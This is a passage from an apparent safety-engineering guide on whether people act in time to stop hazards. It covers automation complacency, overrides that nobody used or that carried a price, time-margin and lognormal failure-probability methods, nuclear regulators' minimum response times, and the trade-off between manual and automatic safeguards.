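People stay watchful when automation fails often. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked participants to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of the failures, so an operator's other duties contribute to the misses.

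Trust also adjusts slowly. Lee and Seppelt note that trust can stay low after a period of unreliable performance, even when the automation works well again. It can also depend on the colours and layout of a display, which have nothing to do with how well the system performs.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong automated suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the correct category about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from about 80 percent to 20. The radiologists had the image in front of them and faced no immediate hazard, so it is not clear that more time would have helped.

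*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar effect on a test track. Seventy-six people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to steer round it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent this.

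That result shows a limit of driver monitoring, the main countermeasure in current vehicles. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, as investigators found Uber's test driver had been before a fatal crash in 2018, but it can't detect that a driver looking at an obstacle is waiting for the car to react.

Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, the warning comes after the driver has spent about 3.5 seconds looking away from the road, for example at a screen low on the dashboard. A car at 130 km/h covers 126 metres in that time. In the earlier braking example, the driver had 1.9 seconds from the warning to T3, so a driver who looked down just as the obstacle appeared would have missed that deadline before the distraction warning sounded. The system can shorten long lapses and make drivers readier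 on average, but an assessor can't rely on it to help when a hazard is already close.

Driver monitoring also varies in quality. In 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated driving systems and found 11 poor and only one acceptable. Some drivers never respond even when the monitoring is good, as in the simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues, so the car still needs a fallback.

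Returning a task to the operator now and then also reduces overtrust. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave participants a short period of manual control in the middle of a session. These participants then noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored it. This is one of the few remedies that exercise both skill and attention, although it sacrifices some of the efficiency the organisation bought the automation for.

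### Nobody pressed the button

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes surveillance video of riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about 12 people walked past him, and the first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes.

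The override would have passed most of the inspection described earlier, because the button was close, needed no special knowledge, and would have taken only a second or two to press. Walking speed and reaction time are irrelevant for the riders who walked past, because they never reached T2.

Indifference may explain some of this, but two riders did pull at McCluskey briefly before moving on. Perez also cites research on street-camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. People who are willing to help may still not notice a button, connect it with what they are seeing, or believe they are allowed to press it. Braddish, in *Escalator accident*, reports that the operator, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), has said anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency. A rider who has never heard this may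 assume that stopping public machinery is a job for staff.

Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

After McCluskey's death, the MBTA ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. In July, the same escalator trapped a second person and was stopped within about two minutes. WHDH (2026) reports that the person just ahead stopped it and that the victim had a hand injury. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June, passers-by had also stopped an escalator after it caught someone's clothing, and that person was unhurt. These outcomes are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the campaign worked. The death was widely reported, which may have taught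 riders as much as the campaign did, and a person standing on the same escalator is more likely to see what is wrong than someone on the stairs beside it.

### When stopping has a price

Employees usually know that an override exists, but they may have to justify using it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. About a third were put in the group offered almost no help, and they had no right of appeal. Employment advisers could change the profile, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Many advisers knew how to make the change, since 49.3 percent had done so at least once.

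Advisers had to justify each change in writing, and a message on the screen reminded them that the system recorded it. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, so spending five minutes on a justification would have nearly doubled the work. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

The job centres did not think the program was nearly always right, which could otherwise explain the low figure. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 percent of them called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. Some advisers also influenced the outcome without using the override. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe advisers who chose how to interpret vague answers, and one office that made sure homeless people were placed in the third profile whatever their score.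 The recorded overrides therefore understate the advisers' influence, and informal workarounds are harder to check or contest.

Targets can keep people from overriding a system just as a ban would. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated claims that people owed money to the welfare system. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that many approved the claims without proper review because management rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

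The standard countermeasure is written permission to stop without blame. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let every employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds. Each unit's qualified operator must also have the power to shut it down. Written authority helps people who are unsure whether they are allowed to act, and makes it harder for a manager to punish them later.

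Written permission to stop unsafe work is not enough by itself. Chevron had a policy that let employees do this, but one of its units kept running while staff investigated a leak that led to a fire. Colleagues will also notice what happens to the first person who uses the permission, particularly if the stop proves unnecessary. A plant could require managers to thank that person and record the lost production under a separate heading, so that it doesn't count against the shift. These measures are sensible, but there is little good evidence that they make people stop dangerous processes sooner.

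Pilots usually continue a landing even when a clear rule requires them to abandon it. If an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, the pilot is supposed to break off the landing, climb away and try again. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report finding that pilots do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings turn out well, which gives pilots little reason to change, and the industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. An assessor who assumed that pilots follow this rule would almost always be wrong, and a longer approach to the runway would do little to change that.

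## Comparing the two times: margins and the chance of failure

When people do act, the assessor can compare the time they need with the time they have. In the tank example at the start, the operator had 20 minutes and needed 12, leaving a margin of 8. Whether 8 minutes is enough depends on how far off either figure could be. A deterministic test sets the required margin in advance and gives a pass or fail, while a probabilistic test estimates how often the person would be too late.

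### The margin test

The deterministic test is

time required + margin ≤ time available

The margin can be a number of minutes or a proportion of the time required. A factor of two means that the time available must be at least twice the time required. The tank operator does not meet this requirement, with 12 minutes required and 20 available, but the parcel attendant does, with 15 seconds required and 33 available.

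Whether to set the margin in minutes or as a proportion of the task time depends on what might go wrong. A locked door adds about three minutes to any task, so allowing double the time covers the delay for a 20-minute task but not for a 2-minute one. Smoke or heavy clothing slows every step, so a proportional margin suits those cases better.

When a job has several deadlines, the NRC allows a separate margin for each. Suppose a worker must close one valve within 10 minutes and another within 30, and a trial shows that the first takes 6 minutes and the second another 8. The whole job takes 14 minutes, which meets a factor-of-two margin against the 30-minute deadline because twice 14 is 28. Closing the first valve does not meet that margin against its 10-minute deadline, because twice 6 is 12.

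### Where the factor of two came from

In 2004 the NRC was drafting a rule on manual actions during fires, which it later abandoned. Its staff found no data they could use directly to derive a margin, so they brought together six experts for two meetings in April and May. The experts' backgrounds included plant inspection, risk analysis, fire, human factors and reactor operation.

The experts were to find a margin that would give high confidence that the probability of failure was low. One version of this aim was for the assessor to be 95 percent confident that people would fail at the action no more than 1 percent of the time. The group thought such exact targets impractical and used them only to convey the intent.

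In the first case, a worker had to pull fuses to keep a fire from opening the reactor's relief valves. The experts assumed that a trial had taken 9 minutes, and each privately estimated how much time to add for what the trial left out. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 30 minutes, so the totals were between 1.1 and 4.3 times the trial time. After they explained their reasons to each other, five of the six chose totals between 2 and 2.3 times the trial time, and the sixth chose 3 times.

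In another case, where the valves had already opened and the crew had to react, the experts' first estimates ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 times the trial time, and the meeting ended before anyone could revise them. For a 24-minute job with two workers in different rooms, the average estimate was about 1.5 times the trial time. In the last case, the experts added 11 to 28 minutes to a base of 32, which less than doubled it. They still settled on a factor of at least two, partly to leave time for workers to notice and correct a mistake. An action that takes 15 minutes in a trial would therefore need at least 30 minutes available.

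The NRC warns that this is not a general rule. The panel's figure also assumes a pessimistic deadline and a demanding trial, in which workers start as far from the equipment as they reasonably might be, wear breathing apparatus if they are likely to need it, and have no special preparation. Doubling the time gives less protection if it comes from an easier trial, and less still if it is a guess. In one extreme case the NRC mentions, people estimated 30 minutes for a complex job on an emergency cooling system, but a fairly realistic trial took nearly 90.

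### The chance of being too late

A margin test treats an action that just passes and one that just fails as opposites, although they are almost equally risky. The NRC accepts that an all-or-nothing test may not work for a complicated action with only tens of minutes available, because the times vary too much. The alternative is to estimate a probability:

P(failure) = P(time required > time available)

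Response times tend to have a long slow tail, like the drivers' takeover times. Analysts often describe this pattern with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If the time available is fixed, then

P(failure) = 1 − Φ(ln(*T*<sub>available</sub> ÷ *T*<sub>median</sub>) ÷ σ)

- *T*<sub>available</sub> is the time available, from T0 to T3.
- *T*<sub>median</sub> is the median time required, within which half of all responses are complete.
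- ln is the natural logarithm.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the response times. It measures how much the times vary in proportion to the median.
- Φ (phi) is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below a given value. Spreadsheets and printed tables provide it.

Suppose people have twice the median response time and σ is 0.4. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and dividing by 0.4 gives 1.73. About 96 percent of the bell curve lies below 1.73, so about 4 percent of responses come too late. The table shows how strongly this percentage depends on σ.

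| σ | Middle two-thirds of responses, as multiples of the median | Chance of being late with twice the median time | Time needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 1% | 2 × median |
| 0.4 | 0.67 to 1.49 | 4% | 2.5 × median |
| 0.6 | 0.55 to 1.82 | 12% | 4 × median |
| 1.0 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 24% | 10 × median |

A factor of two therefore meets the 1 percent target only if the spread is small. If the tank operator's 12 minutes is a median and σ is 0.4, the operator will be late about 10 percent of the time, even with a margin of 8 minutes.

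Real crews can vary more than this. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, timed twelve teams of reactor operators as they diagnosed simulated severe accidents. They sorted the diagnoses into ten groups and fitted a lognormal curve to each. In nine of the groups σ was between about 0.3 and 1.2, and in most it was close to 1. These figures probably overstate the spread for a single complete response, because they leave out the physical work, which may be more predictable, and because most of the groups combine several different actions.

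Anyone who borrows a value of σ should check which logarithm it uses. Weston and colleagues used base 10, so their values must be multiplied by 2.303 for the formula above. They give 0.43 for one group. Using that number unconverted gives a 5 percent chance of being late when given twice the median time, instead of the correct 24 percent.

### When the time available varies too

The formula can also handle a deadline that varies. If the time available follows its own lognormal distribution and the two times vary independently, the assessor uses the median time available and replaces σ with

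√(σ<sub>required</sub>² + σ<sub>available</sub>²)

If both values are 0.3, the combined spread is 0.42. When the median time available is twice the median time required, the chance of failure is then about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for a fixed deadline with the same typical margin.

Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that single figures for the two times can hide this risk, and they recommend estimating the full distribution of each. For the time required, the analyst starts with a distribution based on a large set of simulator times, which captures how much crews differ, and then adjusts it for the conditions of the task.

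The two times may not vary independently. A fierce fire can shorten the time available while its smoke slows the workers. In the extreme case, where the time required always rises as the time available falls, the two spreads add to 0.6 and the chance of failure is 12 percent.

Reducing the spread can therefore lower the chance of failure as much as saving time does. With the deadline fixed at twice the median, reducing σ from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the chance of failure from 12 percent to 1 percent. The designer would have to double the time available to get the same result without changing the spread. A clearer alarm or a fixed place for the valve key may barely change the typical response time but greatly help the slowest crews.

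### Using the curve for diagnosis alone

Nuclear analysts use this formula in the Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiment (HCR/ORE) method. Shalabi explains in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* that the method applies the formula only to the crew's mental response. The analyst subtracts the time needed for the physical work from the time available, then compares the remainder with the crew's median response time. The result is the probability that the crew has not responded within the remaining time. The NRC's 2012 guidelines for fires include HCR/ORE among the detailed methods for actions that need more than a quick screening.

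In the tank example, reaching and closing the valve takes 7 of the 20 minutes, which leaves 13 for a diagnosis with a median of 5. If σ is 0.4, the chance of a late diagnosis is 0.8 percent, compared with the 10 percent calculated for the whole response. If σ is 1.0, which is closer to the simulator results for diagnosis, the chance is 17 percent. An assessor therefore can't apply a σ measured for complete responses to diagnosis alone, or the reverse.

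Subtracting a fixed time for the physical work also counts some successes as failures. If the diagnosis is one minute late but the worker reaches the valve two minutes faster than planned, the tank doesn't overflow, but the method still counts a failure. Weston and colleagues, who divided the time in the same way, noted that this makes the estimate pessimistic. That is true only if the time set aside for the work is long enough for a slow worker.

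### Failures that more time does not cure

On a lognormal curve, the chance of failure approaches zero as the time available grows, so the curve leaves out people who never respond or who stick to a false explanation. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, gives the example of the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators had many hours and still made mistakes. According to the handbook, the question for an action with plenty of time is how likely someone is to make a mistake that prevents the right action from ever being taken.

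The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, calculates these failures separately. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) divides a response into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The analyst estimates the chance that each will fail, given conditions such as noise, training and the quality of the displays, and combines the results into *P*<sub>c</sub>. A second probability, *P*<sub>t</sub>, is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, calculated from the distributions of both. The overall probability of failure is

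1 − (1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose the operator has a 5 percent chance of missing the alarm or misreading the situation for good, and σ is 0.4.

| Time available | Too late (*P*<sub>t</sub>) | Overall failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × median | 15.5% | 19.8% |
| 2 × median | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 3 × median | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 4 × median | Under 0.1% | 5.0% |

Increasing the available time from 1.5 to 2 times the median response time more than halves the risk of failure, but increasing it from 3 to 4 times achieves almost nothing. At that point the designer should work on the alarm, the display or the training.

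The analyst must also avoid counting the same failure twice. Some crews in a simulator respond slowly because they first misdiagnosed the problem and then corrected their mistake. The spread in response times already includes these delays, so *P*<sub>c</sub> should include only mistakes that nobody would correct.

Extra time helps correct a wrong diagnosis if it brings something new, such as another alarm or a different person. The NRC handbook notes that ten more minutes may not change a mistaken belief, but a change of shift may have a significant effect. It also advises analysts not to assign a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 to a single action without a documented reason that an expert has checked. Below that level, causes that are normally too rare to matter may account for most of the failure probability.

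### Multipliers for the time available

The December 2025 edition of the NRC handbook lets analysts use either IDHEAS-ECA or an older, simpler method, SPAR-H. SPAR-H starts with a standard error probability for diagnosis and another for action. The analyst multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, including the available time, and adds the two results.

Bridges has adapted SPAR-H for chemical plants, with his own multipliers for time:

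| Time available, compared with the time the task is expected to take | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Too little | Failure is certain |
| About two-thirds | 10 |
| About the same | 1 |
| At least twice, and over 20 minutes | 0.5 |
| More than four times, and over 20 minutes | 0.1 |

In the lognormal formula with σ at 0.4, doubling the available time from the median cuts the chance of being late from 50 percent to 4 percent. With the multipliers in Bridges's table, doubling the time only halves the probability of error. The two methods cannot be used to check each other, because the formula gives the chance of finishing late, while the multipliers adjust the chance of making a mistake.

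Multiplication can also produce a probability above 1. If the standard probability were 0.01 and the multipliers came to 200, the result would be 2. The NRC handbook gives a correction for such cases, which reduces this result to 0.67. It also tells analysts to count each cause once. If a poor procedure makes a task more complex, the analyst should raise the multiplier for procedures but not the one for complexity.

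### Credit for responding to an alarm

Chemical companies often use a coarser method, layer-of-protection analysis. The analyst starts with how often a fault occurs and multiplies that by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. Bridges allows a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. If a fault would make a tank overflow once in 10 years, counting the operator's response as a safeguard reduces this to once in 100 years. Adding an automatic shut-off that also fails one time in ten would reduce it to once in 1,000 years.

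The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent. Under Bridges's rules, an operator whose error caused the fault gets no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue or confusion that led to the error may persist. An alarm from the control system gets no credit if the analysis already counts that system as a safeguard.

Bridges accepts a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes, written criteria and instructions, no need for help, and some feedback that the action is working. Otherwise the plant must calculate the probability or support it with records of drills. He usually limits the response to half the process safety time, which is equivalent to requiring a factor-of-two margin, so the tank operator fails this test too. The lognormal calculation also puts the operator slightly above 0.1, since a 10 percent chance of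 being late and, say, a 2 percent chance of missing the alarm give an overall failure probability of about 12 percent.

In one of Bridges's calculations, lack of practice raises the probability of error more than any other factor. He starts with a probability of 0.0008 for a task that people perform several times a day. Ordinary fatigue and the lack of a standard for spoken messages together multiply this by 6, and practising only twice a year multiplies it again by about 16. The result is 0.079, which he rounds up to 0.1.

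### How far to trust the numbers

Critics can object that these methods rest on little data. Weston and colleagues worked through a case in which operators had 55 minutes to realise that they must open a valve by hand. Their curve gave a failure probability of 0.0014, but its 95 percent confidence limits were 0.00004 and 0.047, a range of more than a thousandfold. The curve came from 18 observations, which are too few to support a claim that operators fail only one time in a thousand. The estimate can still be useful if the safety argument needs only a failure rate below one in ten, because even the upper limit is below 5 percent.

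The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. The NRC has worked examples with 60 seconds available in which the time required follows a normal distribution. A normal curve looks like the lognormal curve near the median, where most of the data are, but differs from it in the slow tail, where failures occur. When the time available is twice the median time required, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the median gives a 0.04 percent chance of being late. The lognormal curve with σ at 0.3 gives 1 percent, about 25 times as much.

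Experts supply many of the numbers, and the evidence on their judgement is discouraging. Weston and colleagues asked operators and instructors to rate the difficulty of simulator exercises immediately after running them. Ratings of the same exercise often covered almost the entire scale. The ratings only weakly predicted how long crews took to recognise a problem, and did not predict how long they took to decide what to do about it. Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence, since the NRC warns that a dominant member can sway a panel and that minority views can disappear. Newer methods still draw on expert judgement. An NRC-commissioned review of the technical basis of IDHEAS-ECA included asking experts about the chance that the time required exceeds the time available.

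Defenders of the calculation can reply that somebody has to decide whether to rely on the operator, and that deciding without a calculation also depends on judgement, which is then harder to see. In the 2004 exercise, the private estimates and the discussion showed that some experts had overlooked real causes of delay and others had included causes that didn't belong. Analysts can also ask experts for easier judgements. After the difficulty ratings failed, Weston and colleagues asked analysts only to decide which group of timed actions a new action most resembled. Some industries avoid the calculation by using fixed minimum times or, in the car standard ISO 26262, broad classes of how easily drivers can control a failure, but these also depend on somebody's judgement.

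An assessor can reduce false precision by repeating the calculation with every plausible value of σ. For the tank operator, the chance of being late rises from 4 percent at σ = 0.3 to 30 percent at σ = 1.0. If the plant can tolerate 10 percent, whether the design is acceptable depends on σ, which nobody knows well, so the plant must either measure more responses or change the design. An earlier alarm that gave the operator 45 minutes would keep the chance below 10 percent across the whole range.

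## Choosing between a person and an automatic safeguard

If a plant cannot show that its operator will act in time, it can use an automatic safeguard, which acts without waiting for a person. Designers often have to make this choice before anyone has built the control room or timed a crew. The nuclear industry therefore uses fixed minimum times. If a fault leaves the operator less time than the minimum, the designer must automate the action or change the system.

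### The ten-minute rule

By the early 1970s, American reactor designers often assumed that operators would do nothing useful in the first ten minutes of an accident. Bott and Haas's *Safety Related Operator Action* reports that nobody had written down this "ten-minute rule" or given a basis for it, and that designers frequently used other times. The American Nuclear Society released the first draft of a standard to replace it, now called ANSI/ANS-58.8, in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, voted against that draft because it wanted more automation, and suggested minimum times for operator action as long as an hour. The 1976 draft set the minimum at 10 minutes for moderately frequent events and 20 for the two rarer classes. The draft that researchers later tested on simulator crews used 5, 10 and 20 minutes for the three classes.

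Under the draft, the designer worked backwards from the moment when the protection had to be complete. Suppose cooling must be restored within 25 minutes of an alarm (the figures are invented). The operator needs 3 minutes to open two valves and start the pump, and the water then takes 4 minutes to take effect, so the operator must begin by the 18th minute. That satisfies a 10-minute minimum but not a 20-minute one. To meet the 20-minute minimum, the designer would have to automate the pump or save 2 minutes elsewhere.

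The minimum covers only the time before the first action. It gives operators time to recover from the initial stress, diagnose the event, plan a response and check that the automatic systems have worked. Bott and Haas report that the standard's writers knew they had no data to justify their figures. The writers issued the figures anyway because designers and regulators were settling every case separately and needed a consistent basis.

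In the 1984 edition, ANS let the designer provide a safety function through operator action, automatic protection or a redesign of the system. It allowed an operator to perform a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design limits. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* (1991) describes how a working group then checked the time limits against newer industry data. The result, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), still set minimum intervals. The NRC considered adopting it, but its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against this in 1995 because the technical basis was not available for review, as the committee recalls in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000).

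The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements of manual actions, whereas the 1994 edition covered minimum intervals for deciding between an operator and an automatic system. Tracking is a useful addition because a slower pump or an extra step in a procedure can use up the time margin years after someone approved it. ANS reaffirmed the standard on 4 October 2024, according to its *LLWRCC Org Chart*.

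### Thirty minutes in Europe

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a design to need no human intervention for about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) cites the same figure from WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's examples of suitable minimums are 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant.

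WENRA and the British regulator, ONR, both guarantee the operator 30 minutes, but WENRA counts from the event that starts the accident and ONR counts from when the operator receives an indication. If a pipe breaks and the alarm follows 12 minutes later, the operator is guaranteed 30 minutes after the alarm under ONR's rule but only 18 under WENRA's.

ONR sets a 30-minute minimum because errors are most likely just after an event begins, when there are many alarms and nobody yet understands the situation. It states that the figure does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. With a long minimum, designers must provide, for example, a tank large enough to cool the reactor unaided for that period. Meeting the minimum does not show that the operators will succeed, so the plant still needs an analysis of their task. If they need 40 minutes to diagnose a fault, the design can't rely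 on their action before then.

The rule also allows exceptions. ONR's example is a crane driver, who may get credit for a much faster response because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop. A control-room operator facing dozens of possible faults has none of these advantages.

American practice is more permissive. The NRC (2008) commented on an industry paper that lists manual actions plants were already approved to rely on within 15 minutes, such as shutting down the reactor coolant pumps when the coolant comes too close to boiling. The NRC's reviewers repeatedly asked when the minutes started counting. They also objected to the paper's assumption that operators would need almost no time to diagnose a fault once two separate alarms had sounded, because a serious fault can set off many alarms.

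### Eleven minutes at Salem

After a pipe break at a pressurised-water reactor, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, the pumps must switch to water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, some valves moved automatically, but operators had to perform more than ten actions, starting when the tank's low-level alarm sounded.

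In March 1996 the plant changed its emergency procedures so much that the switchover was in effect new. Operators had less time, and in some cases water would temporarily stop flowing to the core. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the plant assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small break. ANSI/ANS-58.8 allows at least one minute for each separate manipulation. At that rate, eleven actions in sequence would leave 18 seconds for noticing the alarm and deciding what to do. Two operators working in parallel could finish sooner, but the plant needed to demonstrate this.

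The plant had not shown that crews could act fast enough in the worst case, in which a valve between the tank and a pump failed to close automatically. The procedures included extra steps for this failure, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce it, so the timed crews never had to perform them. The analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes. The NRC found that the plant lacked adequate evidence that crews would be fast enough, though it did not establish that they would be too slow. It also found that the plant should have sought approval before making the change.

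The same notice describes the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, where tests showed that an emergency intake might supply too little cooling water after an earthquake. The plant proposed that operators would shut off less important uses of the water. To give them time, it changed its assumptions and counted on a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes to survive for at least an hour. The NRC penalised the plant for relying on the canal and the operators without prior approval.

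In such cases, the NRC asks how long the correct actions take and how long operators would need to recover from a credible mistake. It does not accept a manual action as a lasting replacement for a broken automatic safeguard that protects a safety limit. In rare cases, a person may fill in while the plant repairs the automatic system.

### Reviewing the riskiest actions most closely

A full investigation of every manual action would take more effort than some of them deserve. NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions*, also known as NUREG-1764, therefore begins by estimating how much depends on the action. When a plant supplies a risk analysis, the screening has four steps:

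1. Calculate how much the whole change, including any new equipment, increases the risk of core damage or a large early release of radioactivity.
2. Calculate how important the human action is to that risk.
3. Consider what the numbers leave out, such as how well the displays and procedures support the task.
4. Combine these results to place the action in a high, medium or low category.

The second step uses two measures. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the action always failed, divided by the present risk. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that comes from accidents in which the action fails. Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year and would be 5 in 100,000 if operators never performed the action. The risk achievement worth is then 5. If failures of the action contribute 4 percent of the present risk, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.04.

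A reviewer needs to know both how much a human action contributes to the present risk and what the risk would be if the action's failure probability were set to 1. The contribution can be small simply because the analyst has assumed that people nearly always succeed. The second calculation removes that assumption and shows how much the plant depends on them.

For a high-risk action, the NRC examines experience at other plants, the task, staffing, displays, procedures, training, and how the plant tested the action. Medium-risk actions get a shorter review covering similar subjects. For low-risk actions, the reviewer usually checks only that they belong in that category. The screening also takes into account how long a temporary change will last. The NRC says high-risk manual actions are generally undesirable but exist in working plants, and gives as an example the kind of switchover that Salem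 had changed.

### Six remedies when time is short

The operator in the first tank example had 20 minutes and needed 12, which falls short of a factor-of-two margin. The table shows what six remedies, each applied by itself, might do for that tank. The costs are invented.

| Remedy | Time available | Time required | Ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 12 min | 1.7 | – |
| 1. Earlier cue: alarm sounds 10 minutes sooner | 30 min | 12 min | 2.5 | $2,000 |
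| 2. Slower process: half the filling rate | 40 min | 12 min | 3.3 | $10,000, and slower deliveries |
| 3. Nearer control: valve switch in the control room | 20 min | 6 min | 3.3 | $30,000 |
| 4. More staff: a worker near the valve | 20 min | 8 min | 2.5 | $60,000 a year |
| 5. Automatic shut-off, with the operator as backup | 20 min | 1 min for the shut-off | 20 | $50,000, and $5,000 a year for tests |
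| 6. No filling in those conditions | – | – | – | Lost deliveries |

The first two remedies come first because they give every operator, fast or slow, the same number of extra minutes and leave time to correct a mistake. An earlier alarm is cheap, as long as ordinary fillings do not set it off. A nearer control removes the walk but adds a motor and a cable, either of which can fail. An extra worker helps only when present, free and able to hear the instruction. In this example, the worker also costs more in the first year than an automatic shut-off, so the plant should probably not add the worker.

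The order suits a hazard that a person nearly has enough time to respond to. For the roller at the parcel depot, the last moment when acting would have helped came before the cue to act, so no realistic alarm or extra attendant would help. ONR likewise expects new plants to use automatic protection for fast faults without first trying to make a manual response work.

An operator who backs up an automatic shut-off needs enough time to respond after it fails. Suppose the shut-off acts as soon as the alarm sounds, and a lamp shows immediately whether the valve has closed. If it has not, the operator still has almost 20 minutes. If the shut-off acts 10 minutes after the alarm and the operator waits to see whether it works, only 10 minutes remain for a response that takes 12, so the operator could not prevent the overflow. NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2024) accepts a manual backup for digital protection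 systems if people can act within an acceptable time and the same fault is unlikely to disable the backup.

Automation can also cost more than its benefits seem to justify. From 1978 the NRC considered requiring reactors to automate more of their operators' safety actions. NRC's *Item B-17* describes a 1982 estimate that assumed automatic controls failed once in 10,000 demands, while operators failed once in 100 early in an accident and once in 1,000 later. Automating half of the early manual actions and a fifth of the later ones would have cost about $72 million across 143 plants. The equipment alone would have cost $250,000 for a newer plant and $500,000 for an older one. The expected benefit was about four fewer core melts in ten million years of reactor operation.

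The NRC warned that a more detailed analysis could raise or lower the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2000 it closed the issue without new requirements. By then, plants had better simulators and training, and procedures that let operators respond to symptoms without first identifying the accident. The advisory committee agreed that further automation would not be cost-effective. The committee may well have been right, but the original estimate was too uncertain to support that conclusion by itself.

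If the first five remedies fail or cost too much, the remaining one is to stop operating in the conditions that make the action unreliable. The tank's owner could ban deliveries at night, when one operator is looking after two units. This is the most certain remedy if people obey the ban, which the owner can lift once a better safeguard is in place.

### When nobody responds

A dead man's switch, like the enabling device on a robot, stops a machine when its operator lets go. Walk-behind lawn mowers sold in the United States since 1982 have a bar that the user must hold against the handle, and the blades must stop within three seconds of its release. The kill cord on a motorboat connects the driver to a switch and stops the engine if the driver falls overboard. Some people tie the cord to the boat for convenience, so the engine keeps running if they fall.

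A simple switch can also stay pressed after the person operating it loses consciousness. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and his body held down the pedal that would have applied the brakes if released. The train derailed at speed and seven people died. To guard against this, many trains have a vigilance device, which sounds a buzzer every minute or so and applies the brakes unless the driver responds.

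If a train's vigilance device sounds a buzzer every 60 seconds and gives the driver 5 seconds to answer, a train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour can cover 1.8 kilometres after the driver collapses before the brakes come on. The device protects against a collapse on a clear line, but it may act too late for a red signal a few hundred metres ahead, which needs its own automatic protection. A tired driver may also learn to answer the buzzer without looking at the track.

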